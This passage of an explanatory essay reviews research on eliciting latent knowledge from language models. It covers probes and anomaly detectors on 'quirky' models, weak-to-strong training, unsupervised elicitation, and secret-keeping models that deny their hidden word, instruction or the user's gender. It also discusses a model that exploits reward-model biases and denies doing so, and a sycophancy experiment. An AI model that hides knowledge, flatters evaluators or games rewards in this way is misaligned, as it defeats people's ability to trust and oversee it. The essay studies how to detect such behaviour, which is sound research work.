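This is perhaps unsurprising for arithmetic. If Bob's answer is the right sum with one digit changed, the easiest way to produce it is to find the right sum first. Fine-tuning would only have to add a last step to a calculation the original model could already do. The model would then be using the right sum to produce the wrong one, which is closer to what ARC meant by knowledge than what most probing results show. But the experiments measure what a probe can read from the activations, and they don't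 establish that the model's answer depends on the direction the probe uses.

The finding could also be a result of how these models were trained. Pretraining taught them to answer correctly, and a light fine-tuning then taught them to answer wrongly for one name. A model that had been deceptive through a long period of training might store its knowledge differently, or stop computing the truth in contexts where it wasn't needed. Mallen and colleagues cautiously conclude that probes "usually" report a model's knowledge independently of its output, "especially in middle layers", and that the results show promise.

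The researchers' wording became more careful over time. In an earlier abstract, from the programme of the 2024 ICLR conference, they wrote that "simple probing methods" can elicit the correct answer, even on problems harder than those in the training data, but they gave no figure for how often the methods succeed. The abstract of the August 2024 version includes the 89% and 75% figures and names the best method. The definition of ELK also changed slightly. The earlier version refers to tracking the truth "even when the network's overt output is false or misleading", and the later one adds that this matters most in cases that are hard to verify. That brings the definition closer to ARC's, although the researchers know the right answer to every question in the test.

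### What happened to VINC-S

The quirky models let EleutherAI run the test it had lacked for VINC-S, and the method did not perform notably better than others. EleutherAI published the results anyway, "in the spirit of transparency", and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

The team tried many combinations of the four quantities, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. At the earliest informative layer, nearly every combination that included confidence worked about equally well. To see any difference, the team averaged over all the layers, which lowers the scores because some layers contain little information.

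| Method | AUROC, averaged over all layers |
|---|---|
| Best versions of VINC-S | 0.648 |
| Difference in means, labels only | 0.630 |
| Principal component, no paraphrases or labels | 0.611 |

The best versions all put weight on confidence and none on consistency. Averaged over the layers, rewarding consistency made the probes worse, even though consistency was the idea behind CCS. The team had expected the opposite, because rewarding confidence had seemed unprincipled to them. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. But all the effects were small, so I would hesitate to read much into the ranking or the apparent harm from consistency.

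Using the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores mattered much more than the choice of quantities. EleutherAI found that a probe often needed this difference to work well, which fits the earlier evidence that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

The test was also flawed because the probes used activations from a situation that fine-tuning hadn't covered. The team read the activations after adding an answer to the prompt, but fine-tuning had only taught the models what to do up to the point of giving an answer. EleutherAI still thinks paraphrase invariance may be worth revisiting with more capable models, which are more likely to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing.

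### Flagging Bob

The quirky models also suit anomaly detection, ARC's plan to flag outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. Here Alice's prompts are the trusted examples, and the detector has to flag Bob's, which doesn't require identifying which answers are true.

Mallen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for this task, up from 0.94 in the ICLR abstract. This was a promising start, though ARC had not yet precisely defined the underlying idea.

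EleutherAI's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* was less encouraging. It describes new detectors based on attribution patching, a fast way of estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output. These are closer to ARC's idea than detectors that use only activations, because they take account of how the network produces its answer, but none of them consistently did better.

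The team got better results by evaluating whole batches of test examples together than by taking them one at a time. This would help someone checking a large set of training data more than the owner of a SmartVault, who has to decide about a single plan and may never see another like it. The team also found it fairly easy to detect images that someone had altered to fool a classifier, but didn't test whether an attacker could fool the detectors too.

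A second report, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, replaced Mistral 7B with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Detection became much worse on tasks other than arithmetic. On the tasks where detection failed, Llama was somewhat less quirky than Mistral. However, it still made Bob's mistakes, and its average loss across the tasks was lower than Mistral's. The best explanation the team found was that the average activations for Alice's prompts and Bob's prompts were closer together in Llama.

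Suppose that each group's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the two averages. A score along that line has an AUROC of about 0.98 if the averages are 3 apart, but only about 0.76 if they are 1 apart, even if Bob's answers are just as wrong in both cases.

This makes it unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. Two prompts with different names will produce somewhat different activations even when both answers are correct, so a detector might be responding partly to the name. A useful check would be to add a third person, Carol, whose name is also new to the detector but whose questions get correct answers. A detector that flagged Carol as often as Bob would be detecting unfamiliar names. Christiano worried about the same fault in the vault example, where a method might flag a new but successful defence along with the thefts.

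In 2025, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose presented *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* at an ICLR workshop on trust in language models. They tested detectors built from a wide range of activation features and scoring rules on quirky models. The detectors are meant for a modest use, flagging suspicious training examples so that people can investigate or discard them. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the tasks and models. The researchers think the technique may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

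The best probe on the quirky models needed correct labels for Alice's easy questions, and in practice those labels cost money. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines the tradeoff between more labels and better ones. With $1,000, for example, a developer might buy a thousand quick judgements at $1 each or a hundred careful ones at $10 each.

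## Training strong models on weak labels or none

Paying for careful labels helps only while somebody can judge the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns (the first author of the CCS paper), Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a model learns from a supervisor less capable than itself. They used a small language model to stand in for the human and a large one for an AI too capable for humans to supervise. Like ARC's builder, they tried to change what training produces, whereas probes read a finished network.

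### A small model in place of a human

The researchers first fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, and the researchers fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how accurate it could be. The measure is again the share of the gap recovered, this time the gap in accuracy between the supervisor and that copy.

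The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that lets the student disagree |
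| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but none of the improvements worked in all of them. In chess, some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

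The 2021 report's baseline trains on easy scenes that people label correctly. Here the training examples are as hard as the test questions and the labels contain mistakes, a problem the report mostly set aside. Imitating the supervisor fits these labels better than answering correctly does, and Burns and colleagues agree that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. The students' success shows that short fine-tuning runs don't always find the solution that fits the labels best. This is some evidence for the optimists who expected honest generalisation in practice, though ARC's counterexamples were never meant to show that training *would* find the bad reporter.

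The team also tested the baseline more directly by training models only on easy examples. Chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which measure how hard people find them. Models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles did well on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as a model with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, but including harder ones generally raised accuracy.

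### Letting the student disagree

The most successful change on the language datasets was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. If *f* is the student's probability that a statement is true and *f*ʷ is the supervisor's, the loss is

(1 − *α*) × CE(*f*, *f*ʷ) + *α* × CE(*f*, *f̂*),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With *α* at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its view. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the labels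 what the task is.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary confidence loss in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss rounds the student's predictions to true or false, using a threshold that counts half of each batch as true, which assumes that true and false answers are about equally common.

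The extra term strengthens whichever answer the student already assigns the most probability, whether or not it is true. If the student were confidently predicting its supervisor's answers, the term would not change that.

### How much the students imitated

If a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a student that never copies its mistakes can agree with it on at most 70%. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

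Imitation also grew during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It bounds the student's error in terms of the supervisor's quality and advises against training the student for too long.

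Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem shrinks as models improve, and cite ARC's human simulator. Their students had never learned to predict small language models, whereas a future model trained on human text will probably predict very well what people think and say. Human errors may therefore be much easier to imitate, and today's results may be too optimistic. Consistent with this warning, students in a synthetic test with linear probes did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. However, the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

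A second worry is that the large models may have seen similar questions, with good human answers, during pretraining. To check this, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise two vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and the two models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers. But this test can't address the first worry, because vision models that have never read human text are even less likely to have a ready-made model of their supervisor.

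One result is relevant to the probing papers. With correct labels, linear probes on a large model's last layer averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning averaged 82%. The probes averaged 78% when the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probes on correct ones. Training on faulty labels had apparently made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even when the model didn't output them.

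### Labels that predict one another

The next step was to drop the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tune a model on labels it generates for itself. Burns is a co-author here too, as is Fabien Roger. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

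*P* measures how well the labels predict one another. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model assigns to an example's label when given that example and all the other labelled ones. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without *I*, giving every example the same label could score well.

In the paper's small example, the model labels four claims true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Of the 16 possible labellings, four avoid contradiction. Two of those four pair honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, so their labels predict one another badly. In the remaining two, either honesty and correct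 code are labelled more harmless, or lying and cheating are. Both follow a pattern, but the first fits what the model already associates with the word "harmless". CCS could not choose between them because its loss was the same for a probe and its opposite.

Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the search proceeds one label at a time:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
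2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*).

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at first, but less than 1% once *T* reaches 1. This lets the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

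The table compares accuracy after training on different labels, in percent, with CCS probes in the last column.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
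| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

The human labels for the third task were a weak baseline because they came from one crowdworker per example. Wen and colleagues therefore also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with ICM labels and one with the kind of human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. In an earlier version of this experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic described on its blog, the ICM assistant scored higher.

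The blog posts are the most interesting case for ELK because people are bad at the task. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so a model that answered as they did couldn't have reached 80%. This is evidence that ICM can go beyond what its human evaluators know. But someone watching doctored footage of a vault would confidently believe something false, and a model could report that belief instead of the truth. People have no such strong shared belief about who wrote a particular blog post.

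### When the concept isn't salient

ICM finds only concepts that the model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". The model had to pick the better of two poems, and ICM did no better than guessing.

That failure is fairly harmless, since nobody could have guessed the rule from the instructions. It would be worse if the model associated the task with something close to the truth, such as what educated people believe. Those beliefs could score as well as the truth, as with CCS. Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the earlier finding that many features satisfy simple consistency checks. It rules out arbitrary features, but it isn't clear why it would rule out a coherent human view.

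*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* offers a theory of why such methods work. It shows that maximizing coherence amounts to choosing the behaviour with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. ARC's builder also tried penalizing complexity, and the breaker answered that a human simulator may be simpler than a direct translator. The same objection may apply here, since a model pretrained on human writing could plausibly have a very short description of what people believe.

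ICM got 90.9% on the misconceptions dataset, which looks like a good test of this because it covers questions where popular belief differs from the truth. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a group that again includes Roger, reported in 2026 that the consistency rule for this dataset leaked information because it grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires these to be all true or all false, so a model that recognises one as false can label the others false too. The leak may not explain most of the result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

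Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Using the model's own predictions as examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83–100%. On the blog posts, the model's unaided accuracy was about 75%, some 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, so simply prompting the model elicited most of the "superhuman" ability.

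They had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, the accuracy of its labels on the chatbot replies rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels, a user wouldn't know when to stop. When the group used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added about 10 points, while labels generated by the simple methods mostly added nothing, perhaps because larger training runs teach the model something new instead of drawing out what it knows. The group didn't test ICM at that size.

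Canavan and colleagues used the less compute-intensive method of feeding predictions back in their stress tests. Like many of the other methods, it sorted political claims by leaning instead of accuracy, but it did better on comments from a news site. When asked about sexual explicitness, it was the only method that followed explicitness more closely than toxicity, the more salient feature. Wording the task carefully can evidently help, but not reliably.

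### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the flawed feedback but tells the model about the flaws. Each training prompt includes a label describing who will judge the answer. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered, in the hope that the model will answer as if that evaluator were judging it. This method relies on the model generalizing from poor evaluators to good ones, whereas the report's baseline relies on it generalizing from easy scenes to hard ones.

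In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its viewpoint. They then asked the model for articles under a new label, "unbiased". Another language model judged 64.8% of the resulting pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles but didn't improve on the original model.

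In the second, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for pointing out a wrong answer and *s* points for endorsing one, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label showed it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. At test time the label was 0%.

Since *s* averages 1, a model without labels earns the same reward on average whether it flatters or corrects. With labels, honesty earns more whenever the stated suggestibility is below about 67%. The rate of false agreement fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%, although the original model's flattery persisted in three of the nine training runs. The model only had to extend a pattern to a stricter label, because half the evaluators in training already rewarded the truth.

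### What stops it from simulating a better-informed human?

Neither experiment distinguishes a model that reports what it knows from one that simulates a careful human. The labels describe evaluators, so a natural way to earn reward is to predict what the described evaluator would approve of. A careful human would approve of the right answer for one-digit sums and balanced articles, so simulating that person works. In the SmartVault, a careful and unbiased person who watches doctored footage still believes the diamond is there, so simulating that person gives the wrong answer when the diamond is gone.

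A developer could instead describe an evaluator who knows everything the model knows. To predict that evaluator's verdict, the model would have to use what it knows about the vault. But no training example would reward an answer that only such an evaluator could judge, so a model that interpreted the description as "a very thorough expert" would do equally well in training. The 2021 report's method has the same tie, which remains here because the model still learns from feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues examine the limits of feedback in their 2026 impossibility theorem.

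An appendix to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a related objection, that the model may take each label to refer to the actual evaluator behind it and ignore descriptions of evaluators who don't exist. The researchers expect a model to take such descriptions at face value at least partly, but they are uncertain. They also argue that describing how you give feedback is easier than giving the feedback you really want. That seems right for known faults, such as a political slant or a weakness for flattery. It helps less with tampering that nobody has thought of, because the description would have to mention a fault its writer doesn't know about.

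## How "eliciting latent knowledge" changed its meaning in machine learning papers

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps ARC's distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator. Many recent papers on "eliciting latent knowledge" discuss neither, because they use the term for a different problem.

The term "latent knowledge" is older than ARC's report. Education researchers use it for the knowledge they have to infer from a student's test answers. Tshitoyan and colleagues used it in the title of a 2019 materials science paper to mean facts about materials that are implicit in published abstracts. Neither use involves an AI whose answers people can't trust.

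### Definitions from 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model "to report its latent knowledge of off-screen events". They wanted methods that work "no matter how far we scale up our models". Christiano's abstract for a talk on the report describes latent knowledge as "instrumentally useful for achieving a low loss", so a model can have it without hiding anything. The report stresses that its questions are about the outside world, not about whether the AI is "lying".

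A year later, Burns and colleagues replaced "eliciting" with "discovering" in the title of their paper on CCS, a method that reads the activations of an already trained network without training the network to report anything.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (Mallen et al., 2023) applied ARC's term to this version of the problem, defining ELK as finding patterns in activations that "robustly track the true state of the world". Unlike ARC's definition, this one does not mention a training strategy, though "robustly" still requires more than good average accuracy.

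By 2025, the phrase could also mean uncovering something a model hides. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) kept "latent" in the title but mostly used "hidden" or "secret" to describe the knowledge. Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) dropped "latent" and defined the problem as "discovering knowledge that an AI possesses but does not explicitly verbalize".

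Two papers from 2026 put the emphasis back on "latent". *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent knowledge" to mean information about itself that a model can report but that is "inaccessible to external observers". *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean knowledge "not faithfully reflected" in a model's outputs. Its formal definition counts an answer as latent knowledge only if the model gives a different answer.

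The original meaning is still in use. LessWrong's page on the topic defines ELK by quoting ARC, and Friedl and colleagues define it as "designing a training strategy" for a capable AI that honestly reports its beliefs. A reader who sees the phrase in 2026 therefore has to check which problem it refers to.

| Work | What the researchers produce | Who doesn't know the fact | Main difficulty | What counts as success |
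|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | A way to train a reporter | Everyone who might ask | Ontology mismatch, and a human simulator that does equally well in training | Nobody can find a counterexample |
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | A probe trained without labels | Nobody | Finding truth without labels | Average accuracy |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 | A probe trained on trusted examples | Nobody | A trained-in habit of answering wrongly for one name | Share of the performance gap recovered |
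| Cywiński and colleagues, 2025 | Tools for an auditor | A second model acting as auditor | A trained-in refusal | How often the auditor guesses right |
| Dietz and colleagues, 2026 | An add-on that reviews the model's answers | Anyone who sees only the answers | A trained-in denial | Average accuracy on biased and clean answers |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 | A change to the model's activations | Nobody | Wrong or evasive answers | Average accuracy |

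In every row after the first, the researchers know the right answers. This isn't a flaw in itself, because they need the answers to score their methods. But in ARC's problem, the people asking can't check the answer and may not have the concepts to work it out themselves.

The difficulty has changed too. A model that refuses to state a fact could usually put that fact into words. ARC worried that the predictor would have no obvious equivalent of the human concept and that the reporter would never have learned to translate the predictor's representations into human terms, which persuading the model to answer would not fix.

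### The Taboo models

In the board game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. In a May 2025 paper, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to do this, each with one common noun as its secret word. The training conversations contained hints about the noun but never the noun itself, so each model had to infer its own secret word. The conversations included only wrong guesses, which the model always denied, and this taught the models to deny correct guesses too.

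The researchers compared two ways of finding the word. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text, while white-box methods also use its activations. One white-box method, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the network ended there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often match recognisable concepts.

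Each method had ten attempts per model. The table shows how many models revealed their word at least once and how many attempts succeeded overall.

| Method | Models whose word it found | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Most effective prompting method | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
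| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The method that worked on the most models gave the hints to another language model and asked it to guess, without looking for hidden knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model with a hidden objective wouldn't give clues to it. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much the Taboo models differ from the SmartVault, where the footage contains no clue to the theft.

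The researchers conclude that white-box methods can "reliably" extract the secret word. This overstates the result, since the better of the two methods was right about one time in six with a single guess. The task also suits these methods because each secret is a single word in the model's own vocabulary, which is what the logit lens outputs.

### Three families of secret-keeping models

The October paper has three families of models with different kinds of secrets:

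- **Taboo:** a model gives hints about a word, as before.
- **Secret instruction:** the prompt contains an instruction in an encoded form, such as to reply in Polish. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, follows the instruction but won't reveal what it says.
- **User's gender:** Gemma 2 9B gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in other copies a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models use their secrets. For example, they asked the gender models questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender and can't be inferred from the question. The fine-tuned models did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the secret. This is a strength of the design, because most probing papers show only that a fact is present in the activations. Here the model's behaviour also depends on the fact, which is close to the fifth of ARC's signs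 that a model knows something.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, gave it the output of one elicitation technique, and asked it to guess.

When the auditor questioned the models directly, the simplest black-box methods uncovered the secret instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. These methods need no access to a model's internals and change the context of the question so that the trained refusal no longer applies. White-box methods also helped in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations at that moment. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor questioned them directly.

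White-box methods did better on ordinary questions, where the models had to use their secrets to answer. As a check, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from models without secrets. This mostly didn't help, so the useful signal came from the models with secrets.

The researchers also found a flaw in an earlier draft. Its Taboo and gender models had trained only on conversations related to their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout their activations and made white-box methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The models from May had trained only on the word game, so their white-box results may also be too high.

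The success of black-box methods is little evidence of how well they would work on a human simulator. The secret-keeping models had learned to refuse only in some contexts, so a different context could bring out the secret. A human simulator gives the same wrong answer about the diamond however someone asks, because it isn't refusing to answer.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person could probably uncover these secrets in a longer conversation, so their models don't clearly show that anyone needs special elicitation methods. Each secret also came from one short round of training. Secrets that arise during long, complicated training might be spread more widely through the network and harder to read.

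### An honest second persona

Dietz and colleagues train a model to report on itself, which is closer to ARC's reporter than a probe is. They add a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user. Afterwards, they switch the weights on and prompt the model to review what it just did and end with a pass or a fail. The review reaches neither the user nor the model in its normal state. The extra weights therefore can't worsen the model's ordinary answers, which satisfies ARC's requirement that performance stay similar when nobody asks the reporter a question.

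The main test uses a copy of a model that Anthropic built for auditing exercises. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has learned to exploit made-up biases in its reward system, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets. It has also learned to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model without the extra weights | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
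| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

In their abstract, Dietz and colleagues contrast 96% overall accuracy with "near 0%" for earlier results, but the two figures measure different things. A model that denies everything is correct on all the clean answers, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

In the second row, an outside model that had no information about the biases caught nearly half the biased answers, even though the researchers describe the biases as invisible to outsiders. An unnecessary population figure probably looks odd to any careful reader. The honest persona leads the outside model by about 24 points, but part of that lead may come from its training as a reviewer. Giving the outside model the same training would make the comparison fairer.

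The written reviews are better evidence. They often name the specific made-up bias, and sometimes the fictional study that describes it, although neither was in the persona's training data. When the researchers switched on the persona in an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed several of the biases. The persona clearly has access to information that the model had learned to deny.

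It is less clear whether the persona can tell why the model wrote a particular answer. It could remember the list of biases, read the answer like anyone else, and look for a match. In the best version of the method, the extra weights are on while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the persona works from recomputed activations that differ slightly from the originals. A second version reads exactly the activations that the model produced while answering. If those contained important evidence of the model's intentions, we might expect this version to do better, but its average was at most 87.3%. The researchers point out that this version also can't learn to bring out useful signals in the earlier text, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

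Dietz and colleagues recognise the danger that their persona will learn to simulate an outside reviewer. To counter this, they base the training reviews on information an outsider wouldn't have. They run the model with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that nudges it towards misbehaving. Another AI then writes the reviews, knowing which instructions produced each answer.

ARC's objection to labels from a trusted operator applies here too. A persona that infers as much as possible from the text, using everything the labeller could know, would do as well in training as one that introspects.

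The researchers also tried to measure how much the persona relies on such inference. They trained a Gemma model to review its own answers, then mismatched the instructions and the answers, which lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points. When they repeated this with a Gemma model trained to review answers by Qwen, a different model, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Gemma can't remember the reasoning behind answers it didn't write, so the researchers attributed 4.5 points of the original drop to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning.

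This is a clever test, but it works only if surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers. If Gemma's answers depend more on the instructions than Qwen's do, some of the 4.7 points would also come from surface cues. Dietz and colleagues call the split approximate.

The persona generalised well to kinds of misbehaviour it hadn't been trained on, except made-up statistics, which it was very bad at spotting without training examples. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false anywhere. If so, there is no latent knowledge to elicit, and the failure isn't really due to the persona.

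### What MechELK's 78.3% measures

Park and colleagues report that their method finds latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer is "incorrect or evasive". The method doesn't support the figure's apparent implication that models usually know the right answer when they give a wrong one.

The trouble starts with the definition. A model has latent knowledge that *y*\* is the right answer if it says something else and some linear function *φ* of its activations at some layer satisfies

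*φ*(*h* for *y*\*) > *φ*(*h* for *y*)

for every other candidate answer *y*. Here *h* is the model's activations when the prompt ends with that candidate. In a typical case, there are four candidates and each *h* is a list of 4,096 numbers. Four such lists are almost never linearly dependent. When they aren't, there is always a *φ* that equals 1 for whichever candidate you like and 0 for the other three.

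Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. By this definition, it has latent knowledge that the capital is Canberra. But another *φ* ranks Perth first, so the definition would also credit the model with latent knowledge that the capital is Perth. Almost any wrong answer passes this test, whether or not the model has knowledge of the right one.

The method itself has three stages, and someone has to supply the correct answer for each:

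1. **Locate.** Find the features that are more active when the prompt ends with the correct answer than when it ends with a wrong one. Also find the layer where copying in activations from the correct-answer prompt most raises the probability of that answer.
2. **Verify.** Keep the features that make the correct answer more likely when someone strengthens them.
3. **Elicit.** Strengthen those features and see what the model now answers.

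If someone entered "Perth" as the correct answer, the same steps would search for features that push the model towards Perth and strengthen them, and the model might well output "Perth". Park and colleagues don't report testing the method with wrong answers. They would need to do this, and show that the method fails, to establish that it finds knowledge and doesn't just steer the model towards whatever answer is entered.

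The 78.3% appears in the abstract but in none of the tables, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it. The cases it covers presumably include questions to which the model didn't know the answer, and without an independent way to identify those, nobody can say what a perfect score would be. The figure most likely means that in 78.3% of these cases, the second stage found at least one feature that pushed the model towards the answer it had been given.

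Some of the other figures are also unreliable. The text gives average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the six results in the main table average 83.4% and 74.0%. The 78.5% is CCS's score for one model on one dataset. The text therefore understates MechELK's lead, but the mistake is still a reason for caution about the paper's other figures.

Even if all the numbers were right, the method couldn't help the owner of a SmartVault. The owner wants to find out whether the diamond is still there, but would already have to know that to use the method.

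### How eight papers cite the 2021 report

Eight papers give some idea of what researchers now take from ARC's report. Seven came from two searches for recent preprints, one starting from October 2025 and one from January 2026, and the eighth is the Taboo paper of May 2025. A sample this small, found in this way, can't show how common each practice is.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and the paper by Friedl and colleagues are the two of the eight papers that use the report's own problem. Friedl and colleagues summarise the report's argument before giving a formal version.

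Two papers mention ARC's report in passing. Cywiński and colleagues cite it once in the Taboo paper, for approaches that researchers have only "hypothesized". Dietz and colleagues cite it in a single clause and get the order of events wrong. They write that Burns and colleagues' discovery of truthful representations motivated methods for eliciting latent knowledge, and they cite ARC's report for these methods, but the report came out a year before Burns and colleagues' CCS paper.

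Two of the papers don't cite ARC's 2021 report. The October paper on secret knowledge has its own name for its problem and doesn't need the citation. *MechELK*, by Park and colleagues, uses ARC's term throughout but credits Mallen and colleagues with introducing ELK in 2023 and with inventing CCS. It cites neither ARC nor Burns.

Another paper, *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), is about a video model, the kind of system ARC started from. It credits Burns and colleagues with the idea of finding activation patterns that "reliably track the truth", and discusses quirky and secret-keeping models under the heading of ELK. The last paper, *Rift* (2026), is about detecting deception in language models and lists ARC's report first in its bibliography.

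At least some researchers evidently learn about ELK from the probing papers rather than from ARC. It is natural for them to think of ELK as a kind of lie detection, because the experiments look like lie detection.

### A testable problem or a borrowed one?

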